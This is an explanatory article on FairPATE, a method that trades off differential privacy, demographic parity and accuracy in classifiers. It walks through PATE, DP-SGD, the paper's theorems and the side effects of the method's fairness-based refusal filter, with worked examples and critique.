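# FairPATE: Mohammad Yaghini and co-authors on trading off fairness, privacy and accuracy in machine learning

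## The problem the paper addresses and the concepts it uses

FairPATE is a method for training machine-learning classifiers that limits both how much the finished model can reveal about any single person in its training data and how far its predictions may differ between groups of people. Mohammad Yaghini, Patty Liu, Franziska Boenisch and Nicolas Papernot introduced it in February 2023 in the arXiv preprint *Learning with Impartiality to Walk on the Pareto Frontier of Fairness, Privacy, and Utility*. The paper also includes a companion method, FairDP-SGD, which works toward the same limits with a different training procedure.

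A trained model can reveal its training data. *Deep Learning with Differential Privacy* (Abadi, McMahan and colleagues, 2016) mentions an attack that recovered images from a facial recognition system. A model can also predict a disease, or a gender, at very different rates for different racial groups. Engineers can reduce either problem, but doing so usually lowers accuracy and can make the other problem worse.

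Yaghini did this work as a doctoral student under Papernot at the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute. A 2022 fellowship profile from Facebook Research, *Mohammad Yaghini*, describes his research on machine learning governance, including ways for a model's owner to detect that someone has copied it.

Later in 2023 the four authors took a revised version to a workshop on regulatable machine learning at the NeurIPS conference. NeurIPS's *Oral Presentations* (2023) lists it as one of three short talks in its session. They slightly changed the title and the emphasis. In the original abstract, they had warned that current designs bias models in "pernicious, undetectable ways". In the abstract of the workshop version, *Learning to Walk Impartially on the Pareto Frontier*, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues put more weight on improvements that engineers miss when they prioritize one objective.

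### Who chooses the trade-off

In the slides for that talk, Yaghini, Liu and colleagues start from a model that reads chest X-rays. A health system wants it in every regional hospital and hires a private company to build it. Regulators worry about patients' privacy and about unequal treatment, and they want to tell the company what levels of each are acceptable. The company's task then looks like this:

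$$\min_{\omega}\ \ell_{\text{acc}}(\omega)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \ell_{\text{priv}}(\omega)\le\varepsilon,\quad \ell_{\text{fair}}(\omega)\le\gamma$$

Here ω is the model, and the three losses measure its error, privacy leakage and unfairness. The company should find the most accurate model that leaks no more than ε and is no more unfair than γ.

Yaghini and co-authors object to how ε and γ are usually chosen. Engineers ordinarily optimise accuracy and treat ε and γ as hyperparameters, settings that they fix before training and adjust by trial and error. An engineer who settles on ε = 2 early in a project has decided how much accuracy to give up for patients' privacy. Nobody outside the company sees that decision or learns how much accuracy the model would have lost at ε = 1. In their slides, Yaghini and co-authors call this "pre-selection bias", meaning that the team explores only one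 region of the possible trade-offs.

Suppose the engineer does find the most accurate model available at ε = 2 and γ = 0.05. The only loss is then that the regulator never saw the alternatives. Yaghini and co-authors also make a stronger claim, that favouring one objective in the design of the training pipeline tends to produce models that are worse than they need to be. That claim needs proofs and measurements, which the point about hidden choices does not.

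Yaghini and his co-authors propose a design principle they call *impartiality*, which means that a training pipeline should not favour one objective over another. The builder trains many models at different settings and plots the best combinations of privacy, fairness and accuracy found. A regulator then uses the plot to choose ε and γ. The researchers compare this to emission standards, where a public body sets the limit and manufacturers work out how to meet it.

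### What ε, γ and the frontier mean

The privacy limit is *differential privacy*. Take two data sets D and D′ that are identical except that one of them contains a record the other lacks. A randomised training procedure M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

$$\Pr[M(D)\in S]\ \le\ e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S]+\delta$$

Someone who studies the finished model can learn only a limited amount about whether your record was in the data, because much the same model could have come out without it. The number ε is the *privacy budget*, and smaller values mean stronger privacy. Leaving δ aside, ε = 0.1 means that one record can make any result at most about 11% likelier. At ε = 3, it can make a result up to about 20 times likelier, and at ε = 10, the loosest budget in the paper's comparisons, up to about 22,000 times. A bound that loose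 guarantees very little by itself, although the true leakage may be far smaller.

The second number, δ, is a small allowance for exceeding the bound. Abadi and colleagues describe it as the probability that the plain guarantee breaks, and they want it to be less than one divided by the number of records. For UTKFace, a collection of 23,705 face photographs that Yaghini and co-authors use heavily, δ would have to be less than about 0.00004.

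Under differential privacy, each time a procedure consults the private data, it adds to the total privacy loss. Further computation on a differentially private output adds no privacy loss, as long as it doesn't use the private data again. This is called the *post-processing property*.

For fairness the authors use *demographic parity*, the rule that a model should predict each class at similar rates for every group. They measure departures from it with

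$$\Gamma(z,k)=\Pr[\hat Y=k\mid Z=z]-\Pr[\hat Y=k\mid Z\neq z]$$

where Ŷ is the model's prediction, k a class, Z the sensitive attribute and z one of its values. On UTKFace the model predicts gender and the sensitive attribute is race. If it predicts "female" for 55% of the photographs in one racial group and for 48% of all the others, Γ is 0.07 for that group and class. The *fairness violation* γ is the largest such gap that the rule allows, so this model would pass at γ = 0.1 and fail at γ = 0.05.

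The formula has no absolute value, so it seems to detect only groups that receive a prediction too often. This does no harm when there are two classes, because a group that gets too few "female" predictions gets too many "male" ones, or when there are two groups, because a shortage in one is an excess in the other. All five data sets in the paper have two classes or two groups. With more than two of both, a large shortage in one class could go undetected if it were offset by small excesses in many others.

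The authors also considered comparing each group with every other group, or with the whole population including itself. They tested both alternatives, along with comparing each group with everyone else, on 2,000 synthetic data points, filtering out queries that would break the limit. Of these, 1,661 passed under the pairwise comparison, 1,832 under the comparison with the whole population, and 1,772 under the comparison with everyone else. They chose the last as a compromise, partly because a stricter measure would make their algorithm refuse too many queries. That is a sensible engineering reason, but the choice is also a small example of the problem they criticize, because it is a judgement about fairness made partly for the sake of utility, and regulators won't see it on the plot.

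Demographic parity is convenient in practice, since checking it only requires counting predictions by group, not knowing the right answers. This also makes it an odd fit for the X-ray example, because a perfect diagnostician would violate it if a disease were twice as common in one group as in another. The slides list an alternative, equality of odds, which compares error rates between groups. The authors acknowledge that other notions of fairness would require adapting their algorithms.

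The last concept is *Pareto efficiency*. A model ω is Pareto-efficient if there is no other model ω′ such that

$$\ell_i(\omega')\le\ell_i(\omega)\ \text{for every objective } i,\quad\text{and}\quad \ell_j(\omega')<\ell_j(\omega)\ \text{for at least one } j$$

A model is efficient if no other available model does at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. If one model reaches 80% accuracy at ε = 3 and γ = 0.05, and another reaches 82% at the same settings, the first is inefficient. If the second instead reaches 84% but needs ε = 5, neither makes the other inefficient, and choosing between them means deciding how much accuracy to give up for privacy. The *Pareto frontier* is the set of all efficient models.

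### PATE: privacy through a noisy vote

FairPATE extends the version of Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE) that Papernot, Song and colleagues presented in *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (2018).

1. The builder splits the private data into parts that do not overlap and trains a separate model, a *teacher*, on each part. Any learning technique will do.
2. The builder takes an unlabelled example from a public data set and submits it to the teachers as a *query*. Each teacher votes for a class. Write n_j for the number of votes for class j.
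3. A consensus check adds random noise to the largest vote count, drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ₁. If the result falls below a threshold T, the query gets no label and the builder discards it.
4. If the query passes, the mechanism adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ₂ to the count for every class and returns the class with the highest noisy count.
5. Once the privacy budget runs out, the builder trains a new model, the *student*, on the public examples that received labels. Only the student goes into use.

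The student model is trained on public examples and noisy labels, without access to the private data. The post-processing property of differential privacy therefore lets people query it as often as they like without further privacy loss.

The privacy comes from the vote. Each person's record sits in the training set of one teacher, so adding or removing it can change at most one vote. How much one vote matters depends on how close the result is. Papernot and colleagues bound the chance that noise changes the winner i* by

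$$\Pr[\text{output}\neq i^*]\ \le\ \tfrac12\sum_{i\neq i^*}\operatorname{erfc}\!\left(\frac{n_{i^*}-n_i}{2\sigma_2}\right)$$

where erfc, the complementary error function, falls very quickly toward zero as its argument grows. On UTKFace the authors of FairPATE use 100 teachers, T = 50, σ₁ = 40 and σ₂ = 15. For a 90–10 vote the lead is 80, and the formula gives about 0.00008. For a 55–45 vote the lead is 10, and it gives about 0.32.

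If one teacher changes its vote, the 90–10 vote becomes 89–11, and the probability of the winning label falls from 0.99992 to 0.99988. The 55–45 vote becomes 54–46, and the probability falls from 0.68 to 0.65. An observer who sees the label therefore learns almost nothing about any individual when the vote is lopsided, but noticeably more when it is close.

The losing label would be quite informative if it did come out of the 90–10 vote, because one switched vote makes that result almost 50% more likely. But this happens about once in 12,000 queries. To account for its rarity, Papernot and colleagues use a variant called Rényi differential privacy, which averages over outcomes in a way that gives rare ones less weight, and convert the total privacy loss back into ε and δ at the end. The privacy loss they count for a query then shrinks toward zero as the chance of a changed winner does. Because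 this loss depends on the private votes, publishing the exact total would itself reveal information about them. They therefore add noise to the published figure, which raises it by less than half.

The teachers are also most likely to be wrong when the vote is close, so refusing to answer those queries both protects privacy and removes bad labels. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, the 2018 mechanism answered 3,098 queries at ε = 4.96. The original PATE, which had no consensus check and used a different kind of noise, answered 500 at ε = 5.04.

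The check uses some of the privacy budget on every query, whether or not the query passes, which is why σ₁ is usually much larger than σ₂. Papernot and colleagues also recommend a threshold of 0.6 to 0.8 times the number of teachers. The UTKFace settings look strange by comparison, with a threshold of 50 for 100 teachers. There are only two classes, so the winner always has at least 50 votes, and without noise every query would pass. With σ₁ = 40, a 90–10 vote passes about five times in six, a 55–45 vote passes a little more than half the time, and even a unanimous vote fails about one time in ten. The check is therefore a weak filter for consensus on this data set, and many of its rejections are random.

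FairPATE keeps this procedure and adds a further reason to refuse a query, namely that the label would push the fairness violation past γ.

### DP-SGD: privacy inside the training loop

The other common approach, DP-SGD, needs no teachers. Neural networks learn by stochastic gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a batch of examples, computes a gradient (the direction in which to change the model's parameters to reduce its error) and changes the parameters slightly in that direction. Abadi and colleagues made this procedure private with three changes.

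The procedure picks each example for a batch independently, with a small fixed probability. It computes a gradient g for each example separately and, if its length exceeds a bound C, scales it down to length C:

$$\bar g = g\,/\max\!\left(1,\ \lVert g\rVert_2/C\right)$$

Then it adds up the clipped gradients and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σC. Clipping limits how far any one person's record can move the model in a single step, and the noise hides the remaining effect. Random sampling reduces the privacy loss further, because most steps don't use a given person's record.

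An accounting method adds up the privacy loss over the whole training run. In one example from Abadi and colleagues, with 1% of the data in each batch, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and 10,000 steps, their method gives a bound of ε ≈ 1.26. The best earlier theorem gives a looser bound of ε ≈ 9.34 for the same run, so a reported ε depends partly on how tight the accounting method's bound is.

Clipping, a privacy measure, can also reduce fairness. Examples from under-represented groups tend to produce larger gradients, so clipping removes more of what the model could have learned from them. FairDP-SGD adds a fairness term to the quantity that training minimises, to correct for unequal predictions.

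### Reading the frontier

Both methods can refuse to answer a query once the model is in use, so the authors report *coverage*, the share of queries the model answers, alongside accuracy. A model can look accurate and fair because it refuses problematic queries, and coverage shows how often it refuses.

Yaghini and co-authors give an example for a decision maker. With the privacy budget held at ε = 3, loosening the fairness limit from γ = 0.05 to γ = 0.1 raises the share of queries answered from 84% to 89% and raises accuracy by 1.5%. A hospital system with the same trade-offs would get answers for five more X-rays in every hundred, and slightly more accurate answers overall, but the allowed gap between groups would double.

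Mathematics alone can't determine whether to accept the trade-off. That depends on what happens to a patient whose X-ray the model declines, and on how much harm the wider gap does and to whom. The people who train the model have no special knowledge of either. Yaghini and co-authors leave the decision to others because algorithm designers do their work before any human judgement takes place, so a careless design can remove options without the people responsible ever learning they had them.

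The arrangement assumes that whoever chooses the trade-off can also get someone to build a model that achieves it. Yaghini, Liu and colleagues (2024) later pointed out in *Regulation Games for Trustworthy Machine Learning* that a recommended trade-off may be impossible to carry out when one organisation trains the model and others audit it, each with its own aims.

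## Where in the training pipeline fairness can be enforced

Engineers can make a classifier fairer by changing its training data, its training procedure or its outputs. A PATE pipeline has two layers of models, the teachers and the student, so engineers can make each of these changes at either layer, and they can also change the vote between the layers. Yaghini and colleagues list these seven places and two others that do not depend on PATE's structure.

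| Position | Where the fairness step acts | View of Yaghini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each teacher's share of the private data | Reject: extra privacy cost |
| 2 | Each teacher's training | Reject: extra privacy cost |
| 3 | Each teacher's votes | Reject: extra privacy cost |
| 4 | The combined vote | Keep, as the core of FairPATE |
| 5 | The newly labelled public data, before the student trains on it | Reject: wastes labels that used up privacy budget |
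| 6 | The student's training | Reject, on experimental results |
| 7 | The finished model's answers | Inefficient alone, but useful alongside 4 or 8 |
| 8 | The training of one private model that replaces teachers and student | Keep, as FairDP-SGD |
| 9 | The whole private data set, before any training | Extra privacy cost, under their Theorem 3.1 |

At position 4, the step that checks whether a label would reveal too much can also reject it on fairness grounds, so neither objective comes first. Yaghini and colleagues call the positions on either side of it non-impartial and conclude that position 4 is the only viable one within PATE. But the order of the two steps matters only if it harms privacy, fairness or accuracy, so their conclusion depends on whether each rejected position does the specific harm they attribute to it.

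At position 8, in DP-SGD, measuring the gap between groups on the training data would use up privacy budget, and a random batch is often too small to measure it well. Larger or deliberately balanced batches would weaken the privacy gained from random sampling. FairDP-SGD avoids these problems by measuring the gap on unlabelled public data, which works because demographic parity can be measured without the correct labels.

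The order of operations also matters within a single DP-SGD step. In *PFGuard*, Kim, Roh and colleagues (2024) consider a common fairness technique that scales up the gradients of under-represented groups. Scaling after clipping can push a gradient above the bound C, and the privacy guarantee then no longer holds. If the scaling comes first, clipping cuts the enlarged gradients back to C and removes part of the correction. FairDP-SGD adds its fairness term before clipping, so its privacy guarantee still holds, but clipping can shrink the correction.

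### Correcting the data before private training

Suppose an engineer removes records from the private data until it meets a fairness limit γ, then trains on the rest with a procedure that satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy. According to Theorem 3.1, the pipeline as a whole satisfies

$$\left(K\varepsilon,\ K e^{K\varepsilon}\delta\right)\text{-differential privacy, with}\quad K = 2+\left\lceil\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\right\rceil$$

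where the half-brackets mean rounding up. The guarantee gets weaker because one person's record can change which other records the filter keeps. For each label, the filter in the proof removes records from the larger group until the two groups' shares of that label differ by less than γ. If the smaller group has m records, the larger may keep m + c, where

$$\frac{c}{2m+c}<\gamma,\quad\text{so}\quad c<\frac{2\gamma m}{1-\gamma}$$

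If γ = 0.05 and m = 9, c must be below 0.95, and the filter keeps nine records from each group. If one more person from the smaller group joins, c must be below 1.05, and the filter keeps ten records from the smaller group and eleven from the larger, so one new person adds three records to the training set. Adding a person to the larger group has less effect, because the filter either leaves the new record out or keeps it in place of another.

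Under a rule called group privacy, a procedure that limits the influence of one record also limits the influence of K records, but the bound loosens quickly as K grows. At γ = 0.05, K is 3. A procedure with ε = 3 and δ = 0.00001 for one record then has a provable guarantee of only ε = 9 and δ ≈ 0.24 for three. To end up with ε = 3, the engineer would have to train at ε = 1 with a δ about 60 times smaller than the final target.

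The figure for δ is larger than it needs to be. Applying the definition of differential privacy three times gives an allowance of δ(1 + e^ε + e^{2ε}), or about 0.004, which is still 100 times too large for a data set the size of UTKFace. The multiplier is the same for every γ above zero and up to one third, so tightening the fairness limit from 0.2 to 0.01 does not weaken the privacy guarantee under this theorem.

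The theorem requires exactly two groups, but three of the paper's five data sets have more, including UTKFace with five. It also requires a fixed ordering of all possible inputs, for example by pixel values, so that the filter always discards records in the same order. Finally, the filter must work offline, with access to the whole data set. The filter that Yaghini and colleagues describe for actual use instead takes records one at a time and keeps running counts, so an early record could affect decisions about many later ones.

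The proof also measures unfairness differently from the rest of the paper. It compares each group's share of the records with a given label, whereas Γ compares how common the label is within each group. Suppose one group has 900 people and the other 100, and half of each have the label. Γ is zero, so nothing needs correcting, yet the filter in the proof would discard 395 of the larger group's 450 records with that label. If the proof used Γ, a new record would also change its group's rate for every other label, so the proof could no longer treat each label separately.

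Even where the conditions hold, the theorem gives only an upper limit on privacy loss. The loss does triple for some procedures. If the "training" consists of publishing a noisy count of the records, one new person can shift the count by three, and noise suited to a shift of one hides a shift of three much less well. By contrast, a neural network trained on 20,000 photographs may barely change when three more are added. The theorem supports the claim that an engineer who filters this way can no longer promise the original ε based on the training procedure alone. In the workshop abstract, however, Yaghini and colleagues present their theory as showing that a fairness step followed by private training is "non-impartial".

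They also suggest avoiding the problem by calibrating the filter on public data. If the decision to keep a record depends only on that record and on public statistics, one person's data can't change which other records are kept.

### Correcting fairness after the noise

The noise that makes PATE's vote private sometimes changes the winning class, most often when the vote is close. The number of teachers also affects how often this happens, as Tran and Fioretto show in *On the Fairness Impacts of Private Ensembles Models* (2023). At the noise level used for UTKFace, a unanimous vote flips about once in a million queries with 100 teachers, but about 17% of the time with 20.

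Flips like these can undo parity. Suppose the teachers would predict "female" for 60% of the photographs in both group A and group B. In group A, nearly all the votes are lopsided, so the noise changes almost nothing. In group B, they are all about 55–45, so the noise flips about 32% of them. Group B's rate then falls to 0.6 × 0.68 + 0.4 × 0.32, or about 54%, which creates a gap of about six percentage points. Noise can also narrow a gap, because equal flipping rates pull every group's rate toward one half. Tran and Fioretto identify examples close to the decision boundary as one source of unequal harm from PATE's noise, but they measure harm as lost accuracy, so their results don't show how often the noise breaks demographic parity.

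Yaghini and colleagues cite this label shift as the fairness drawback of positions 5 to 7, where the correction comes after the vote. It seems to be a better argument against relying on positions 1 to 3, where the correction comes before the noise. An engineer who balances the student's data at position 5 uses labels that already contain the noise, and their remedy for label shift is the fairness filter at position 7. At most, the noise makes the labels more uneven, so the engineer has to discard more of them.

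Their objection to position 5 is stronger here because discarding labels wastes privacy budget. At position 5, the teachers label public examples without regard to fairness, and the engineer then discards those that would push the violation past γ. If the teachers label 1,000 examples and the engineer discards 150, the student learns from 850, but the privacy loss is that of 1,000. The teachers could have used the wasted budget to label more examples that the student would keep. PATE uses less of its budget on a query that fails the consensus check than on one it answers. For position 4 to do better than position 5, it would have to refuse a query before using the budget to label it. Whether it does depends on the order of steps in FairPATE's algorithm.

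The same objection doesn't apply to position 6, where the student trains on every label with an added fairness term, or to position 7, where refusing a query uses no privacy budget. Yaghini and colleagues rely on experiments to argue against those two.

### Do fair teachers cost extra privacy?

Yaghini and co-authors use Theorem 3.1 to reject positions 1 to 3. PATE protects the combined vote, not the individual teachers, so they treat any fairness step before the vote as a case of correcting the data before private training, with the same penalty K. They don't report a comparison with a version of PATE that enforces fairness at these positions, so the rejection depends entirely on whether the theorem applies.

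In PATE as Papernot and colleagues define it, each person's record reaches only one teacher, so the theorem doesn't appear to apply when the engineer corrects each teacher's data separately. Suppose the engineer randomly assigns records to 100 teachers, then balances each teacher's part separately. Adding one record to a part might change three or thirty of the records that its teacher trains on. That teacher may then vote differently on every query, but the other 99 votes stay the same. PATE's noise already allows for one changed vote per query, whatever caused it, so the privacy calculation doesn't involve K.

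This reasoning covers a fairness constraint in each teacher's training (position 2) and a correction to each teacher's votes (position 3), as long as the correction uses no other teacher's private data. The penalty does apply if the engineer balances the data before splitting it (position 9 followed by PATE), because one new record can then change three records that belong to three different teachers, and so change three votes at once.

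Kim and colleagues reach the same conclusion about PFGuard, their system for generating synthetic images. Each of its teachers trains on batches that include small groups more often, and they point out that one record still affects only one teacher. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, they compared PFGuard with the same private generator without fair teachers, both at ε = 10. Fair teachers reduced the imbalance between the generated groups from 0.383 to 0.242 but made the images slightly worse. Directly reweighting the generator's training reduced the imbalance to 0.044 but raised ε to 13 because it needed more training steps.

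### SF-PATE: passing fairness from teachers to student

A classifier with fair teachers existed before FairPATE. Tran, Zhu and colleagues posted an early version of *SF-PATE* (2023) in 2022. They asked whether a student can acquire fairness from its teachers through a private vote, and built two variants.

In the *fair-teacher* variant, each teacher trains under a fairness constraint on its own part of the data, as at position 2. The teachers then cast noisy votes on class labels, and the student trains on the results without a fairness constraint. In the *fair-student* variant, the teachers are ordinary classifiers that predict which group a person belongs to. Their noisy votes supply the group labels that the student needs to train under a fairness constraint, as at position 6. In both variants, the engineer can use an existing fair-training method without a new privacy analysis.

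In the extended version of the paper, Tran and colleagues prove for the fair-teacher variant that changing one person's group can affect at most one teacher, and so change at most one vote. The argument against the penalty K is the same, but SF-PATE's guarantee is weaker because it protects only a person's group membership and treats all other features as public. The fair-teacher variant can also protect the class labels, but only if the engineer switches off a term that pulls the student toward an ordinary model trained on the true labels. Tran and colleagues left that term on in their experiments. An ε of 1 in SF-PATE is therefore a much weaker guarantee than an ε of 1 in FairPATE, which covers a person's whole record.

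They tested both variants on four tabular data sets and on UTKFace, with 100 random seeds each, against two earlier methods. One adds fairness constraints to DP-SGD, and the other randomises people's recorded groups before fair training. On the tabular data, the fair-teacher variant always did better than both, and the two variants' average accuracy was within 2% of that of models trained without privacy. On an income data set, each variant took just under a minute to train, compared with about two minutes for the randomising method and more than 20 for the one based on DP-SGD. The fair-teacher variant often had smaller fairness violations than the fair-student one. These results suggest that position 2 is workable, but they don't show how it compares with position 4 under the same privacy guarantee.

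A vote among fair teachers can still be unfair, for reasons that have little to do with privacy. Suppose 100 teachers each approve 60% of the loan applicants in group A and 60% in group B. In group A they all approve the same people, so the majority approves 60%. In group B each teacher chooses its 60% independently, so most applicants get about 60 votes, and the majority approves about 97% of them before any noise is added. Tran and colleagues bound the combined vote's fairness violation by how much the joint distribution of the teachers' votes and the true labels differs between a group and the whole population. They describe this condition as non-restrictive, but in the loan example the difference is large even though every teacher satisfies parity.

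Yaghini and co-authors' bound on the fairness violation of the fair-student variant becomes too loose when a group is small. If the noisy vote shifts the probability of belonging to a group by at most 0.01 for any input, the bound allows an additional violation of about 0.08 when there are two equal groups. When the smallest group is 10% of the population, it allows more than 2, which is uninformative because the violation can't exceed 1.

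Each fair teacher also needs enough data from every group. FairPATE's set-up for UTKFace has 100 teachers, which leaves each with at most about 220 photographs, divided among five racial groups. Kim and colleagues suggest using no more teachers than the smallest group has records, so that each teacher can expect at least one record from that group. That is a very low minimum for demographic parity, because a teacher with one photograph from a group can only estimate that group's rate as 0% or 100%.

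## How FairPATE labels data and what its privacy proof shows

FairPATE applies its fairness rule at position 4, while it combines the teachers' votes. Yaghini and colleagues call this voting procedure Confident&Fair-GNMax. For each public example, it takes the example itself, x, and the group z of the person it describes. It also keeps a table of counts m(z, k), the number of people in group z who have received label k so far. It then works through five steps:

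1. Run PATE's consensus check. If the query fails, return no label.
2. Run PATE's noisy vote, and call the winner k.
3. If group z has received fewer than M labels so far, add one to m(z, k) and return k, whatever this does to the gap between groups.
4. Otherwise, calculate what the gap would be if this person received label k:

$$\frac{m(z,k)+1}{\sum_{k'}m(z,k')+1}\;-\;\frac{\sum_{z'\neq z}m(z',k)}{\sum_{z'\neq z}\sum_{k'}m(z',k')}$$

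5. If the gap is below γ, add one to m(z, k) and return k. If not, return no label and leave the counts as they are.

In the formula, the first fraction is the share of group z's labels that would be k, and the second is the share among everyone else.

Suppose γ is 0.05 and the initial phase is over. Of group A's 50 labels, 30 are class 1, compared with 28 of 50 for everyone else. The teachers now choose class 1 for another photograph from group A. Group A's class-1 rate would become 31/51, or 0.608, which is 0.048 above everyone else's 0.56, so FairPATE releases the label. If the teachers also choose class 1 for the next photograph from group A, the gap would be 32/52 − 0.56 = 0.055, which is above γ, so FairPATE refuses to release that label. It would release a class-0 label for the same photograph, because group A's class-0 rate would be 21/52, or 0.404, which is below everyone else's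 0.44.

If everyone else belongs to a single group B, FairPATE would also refuse a class-0 label for B at this point, because B's class-0 rate would then be 23/51, which is 0.059 above A's.

### The initial phase

Yaghini and co-authors added the initial phase because a rate based on a few labels is a poor estimate. Its length has to suit the fairness limit, γ. They found that the number of labels falls sharply at γ = 0, because once the groups have exactly equal rates, any further label would create a gap. Small positive limits can cause a milder form of this problem. If every group's labels are split evenly between the two classes and one group has 48 labels, one more label of either class would move that group's rate by about 0.0102, so at γ = 0.01 FairPATE would reject a label of either class.

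Step 3 also counts only the labels of the query's group. If group A has completed its initial phase and everyone else has received only two labels in total, both class 0, FairPATE compares A's class-1 rate with a rate based on two people. It will not give A a class-1 label if that would leave A's class-1 rate at 5% or more.

Even with larger samples, chance can push the gap past the limit. If two groups have 50 labels each and the teachers favour neither, the measured gap will exceed 0.05 in either direction about six times in ten. For UTKFace, there are 1,500 unlabelled photographs across five racial groups, an average of 300 per group. The standard error of the gap for a group of that size is about 0.03, so a limit of 0.01 will often make FairPATE correct gaps that arise by chance.

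With a very small privacy budget, the teachers label so few examples that the initial phase never ends. Yaghini and colleagues could not reach small gaps in this setting.

### Why the student needs a filter too

The student trains only on examples that passed the fairness test, but its predictions can still break the limit. Suppose the teachers would choose class 1 for 60% of group A's photographs and 50% of everyone else's. FairPATE narrows this gap by leaving out some photographs, but the ones it keeps look much like the ones it leaves out. A student trained on them will still assign class 1 to roughly 60% of group A's photographs when queries are unfiltered. Yaghini and colleagues say more generally in their workshop slides that optimising for fairness during training does not guarantee fairness in use.

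They therefore add the fairness filter at inference, repeating steps 3 to 5 with the student's prediction in place of the teachers' vote. FairDP-SGD uses the same filter.

To run it, an operator must know the group of every person who submits a query and keep a running count of all earlier answers. A hospital may have its patients' race on record, but a company that classifies strangers' photographs would have to ask or guess. If several hospitals use the model, they must also decide whether to share one count. Parity within each hospital doesn't guarantee parity overall, because the hospitals may differ in their mix of patients and rates of disease.

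The count also creates a privacy risk for people who use the model. A refusal depends on the answers that earlier users received, so it reveals a little about those users. The paper's ε doesn't cover this risk, because differential privacy here protects only the people in the training data.

### Side effects of the filter

FairPATE can treat two people from the same group with identical photographs differently because of who came before them. In the example above, it refuses the second class-1 photograph from group A. If a class-0 photograph from the same group had arrived just before, the gap would have been 32/53 − 0.56 = 0.044, and FairPATE would have accepted the class-1 photograph.

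The limit applies to the average over all answers since the model went into use, so a large gap in recent answers can persist for months without breaking it. Suppose group A has received 10,000 answers, half of them class 1, and the share is the same for everyone else. At γ = 0.05, the filter would then allow 1,111 class-1 answers in a row for group A before refusing one.

The parity calculation also leaves out people whom the filter refuses. Suppose a model would approve 60 of 100 loan applicants in group A and 50 of 100 in group B. If the filter withholds 12 of group A's approvals, the model approves 48 of the remaining 88, or 54.5%, and the gap of 4.5 percentage points is within the limit. The reported violation stays the same whatever happens to those 12 applicants, but if a loan officer approves them all, the actual gap is back to ten points, and if the officer rejects them all, group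 A ends up two points behind.

The filter also checks only one gap, the one for the group and class that the new answer would add to. This is enough with two groups and two classes, but not with more. Suppose groups A, B and C have 50 answers each, of which 28, 28 and 26 are class 1. Group C's share of class-0 answers is then 0.04 higher than that of A and B combined. The next three queries come from A, B and A again, and all receive class-1 answers. Each answer passes the check, with a gap of about 0.03 or less. But together they raise group C's class-0 gap to 0.053, which is above the limit, even though nobody from C submitted a query.

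With five groups of equal size, the class-1 rates of four could rise together until the fifth was almost 4γ behind. The gap could be even larger if the fifth group were smaller than the others. Later queries from the fifth group would narrow the gap, because the filter would reject its class-0 answers and allow its class-1 answers. The problem is therefore worst for small groups that rarely use the model.

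### Who gets refused

Yaghini and colleagues report coverage on the real data sets as a single figure for all groups. But their synthetic test of 2,000 queries, which they used to choose a fairness measure, includes counts by group and class. The refusal rates below are calculated from those counts for the measure they chose.

| Group | Class-1 rate before filtering | Class-0 queries refused | Class-1 queries refused | All queries refused | Class-1 rate after filtering |
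|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 47% | 6 of 324 (2%) | 69 of 287 (24%) | 12% | 41% |
| 1 | 39% | 49 of 420 (12%) | 30 of 274 (11%) | 11% | 40% |
| 2 | 36% | 103 of 445 (23%) | 21 of 250 (8%) | 18% | 40% |

The counts imply 1,722 answered queries, but the paper gives a total of 1,772. The total is probably wrong, because the counts produce nearly equal rates for the three groups, which is what the filter is meant to do.

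Group 2 has the highest refusal rate, at 18%, but refusal rates differ more within groups than between them. In group 0, the filter refused class-1 queries more than ten times as often as class-0 queries. If class 1 means approval for a loan, the filter mostly withholds approvals from the group that gets the most approvals, and rejections from the group that gets the fewest approvals. Whether this helps anyone depends on what happens after the filter refuses a query.

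Other systems withhold predictions that are too uncertain. *Unequal Uncertainty* (Sargeant, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that uncertain predictions are more common for under-represented groups. Their cases therefore go more often to a human, who decides without the model's help and may be slower and less consistent. Sargeant and colleagues argue that this difference in procedure can itself count as a disadvantage under the UK's Equality Act 2010. They think it is legally safer to show the prediction with a warning. An uncertainty threshold at least applies the same rule to everyone, whereas FairPATE's filter can withhold an answer from one group that it would give to another.

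Refusal rates can also differ between groups without anyone intending it. *VISTA* (2026) reports how often six models that interpret images declined to answer questions about people. Qwen2-VL refused for 50.8% of Asian people and 35.4% of Black people. Phi-3.5-Vision refused for 64.7% of Asian people and 49.1% of Middle Eastern people. The other four models rarely refused for any group. These refusals were mostly disclaimers about judging by appearance or statements that the model could not describe the person, so the rates don't predict how a parity filter would behave.

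Other methods refuse on fairness grounds less arbitrarily. Lenders, Pugnana and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable and Fair Mechanisms for Abstaining Classifiers*, compare a suspect prediction with the outcomes of similar people in other groups. If their system withholds the prediction, it gives a human reviewer the reason. The decision depends on the person's case, not on who came earlier. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (2021) uses unlabelled data to work out a refusal rule in advance, with guarantees on fairness and the refusal rate. FairPATE's operator sets only γ and finds out afterwards how many people the model refused to classify.

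### What a fairness refusal costs in privacy

Steps 3 to 5 of the voting procedure use the noisy winner k, the public example's group and counts of labels already released, without using the private data again. Yaghini and colleagues therefore conclude that, by the post-processing property, the fairness test adds nothing to the privacy loss. FairPATE leaks no more than PATE for the same series of queries.

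Yaghini and co-authors also make the stronger claim that fairness refusals save privacy budget, and they use it to explain why FairPATE is more accurate than position 5 in some comparisons.

The post-processing property doesn't support that claim. A refusal at the consensus check adds little privacy loss because the procedure stops at step 1, before it looks for the class with the most votes. A fairness refusal comes after step 2, when the procedure has already used the votes for every class.

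With two classes, a refusal known to be for fairness reveals the withheld label. Once a group has at least 1/(2γ) labels, or ten at γ = 0.05, at most one class can fail the fairness test, and anyone who has the earlier labels can work out which. In the worked example, a fairness refusal for group A means that the noisy vote chose class 1.

FairPATE returns the same blank result for both kinds of refusal, which makes a single refusal harder to interpret but doesn't remove the leak. Suppose the teachers vote 55–45 for class 1 on a photograph from group A, when only class 0 would pass the fairness test. With the UTKFace settings, noise causes FairPATE to release class 0 with a probability of 0.175, and otherwise it releases nothing. If one teacher switches to class 0, the probability rises to 0.191, so the private votes still affect whether the photograph enters the student's training set.

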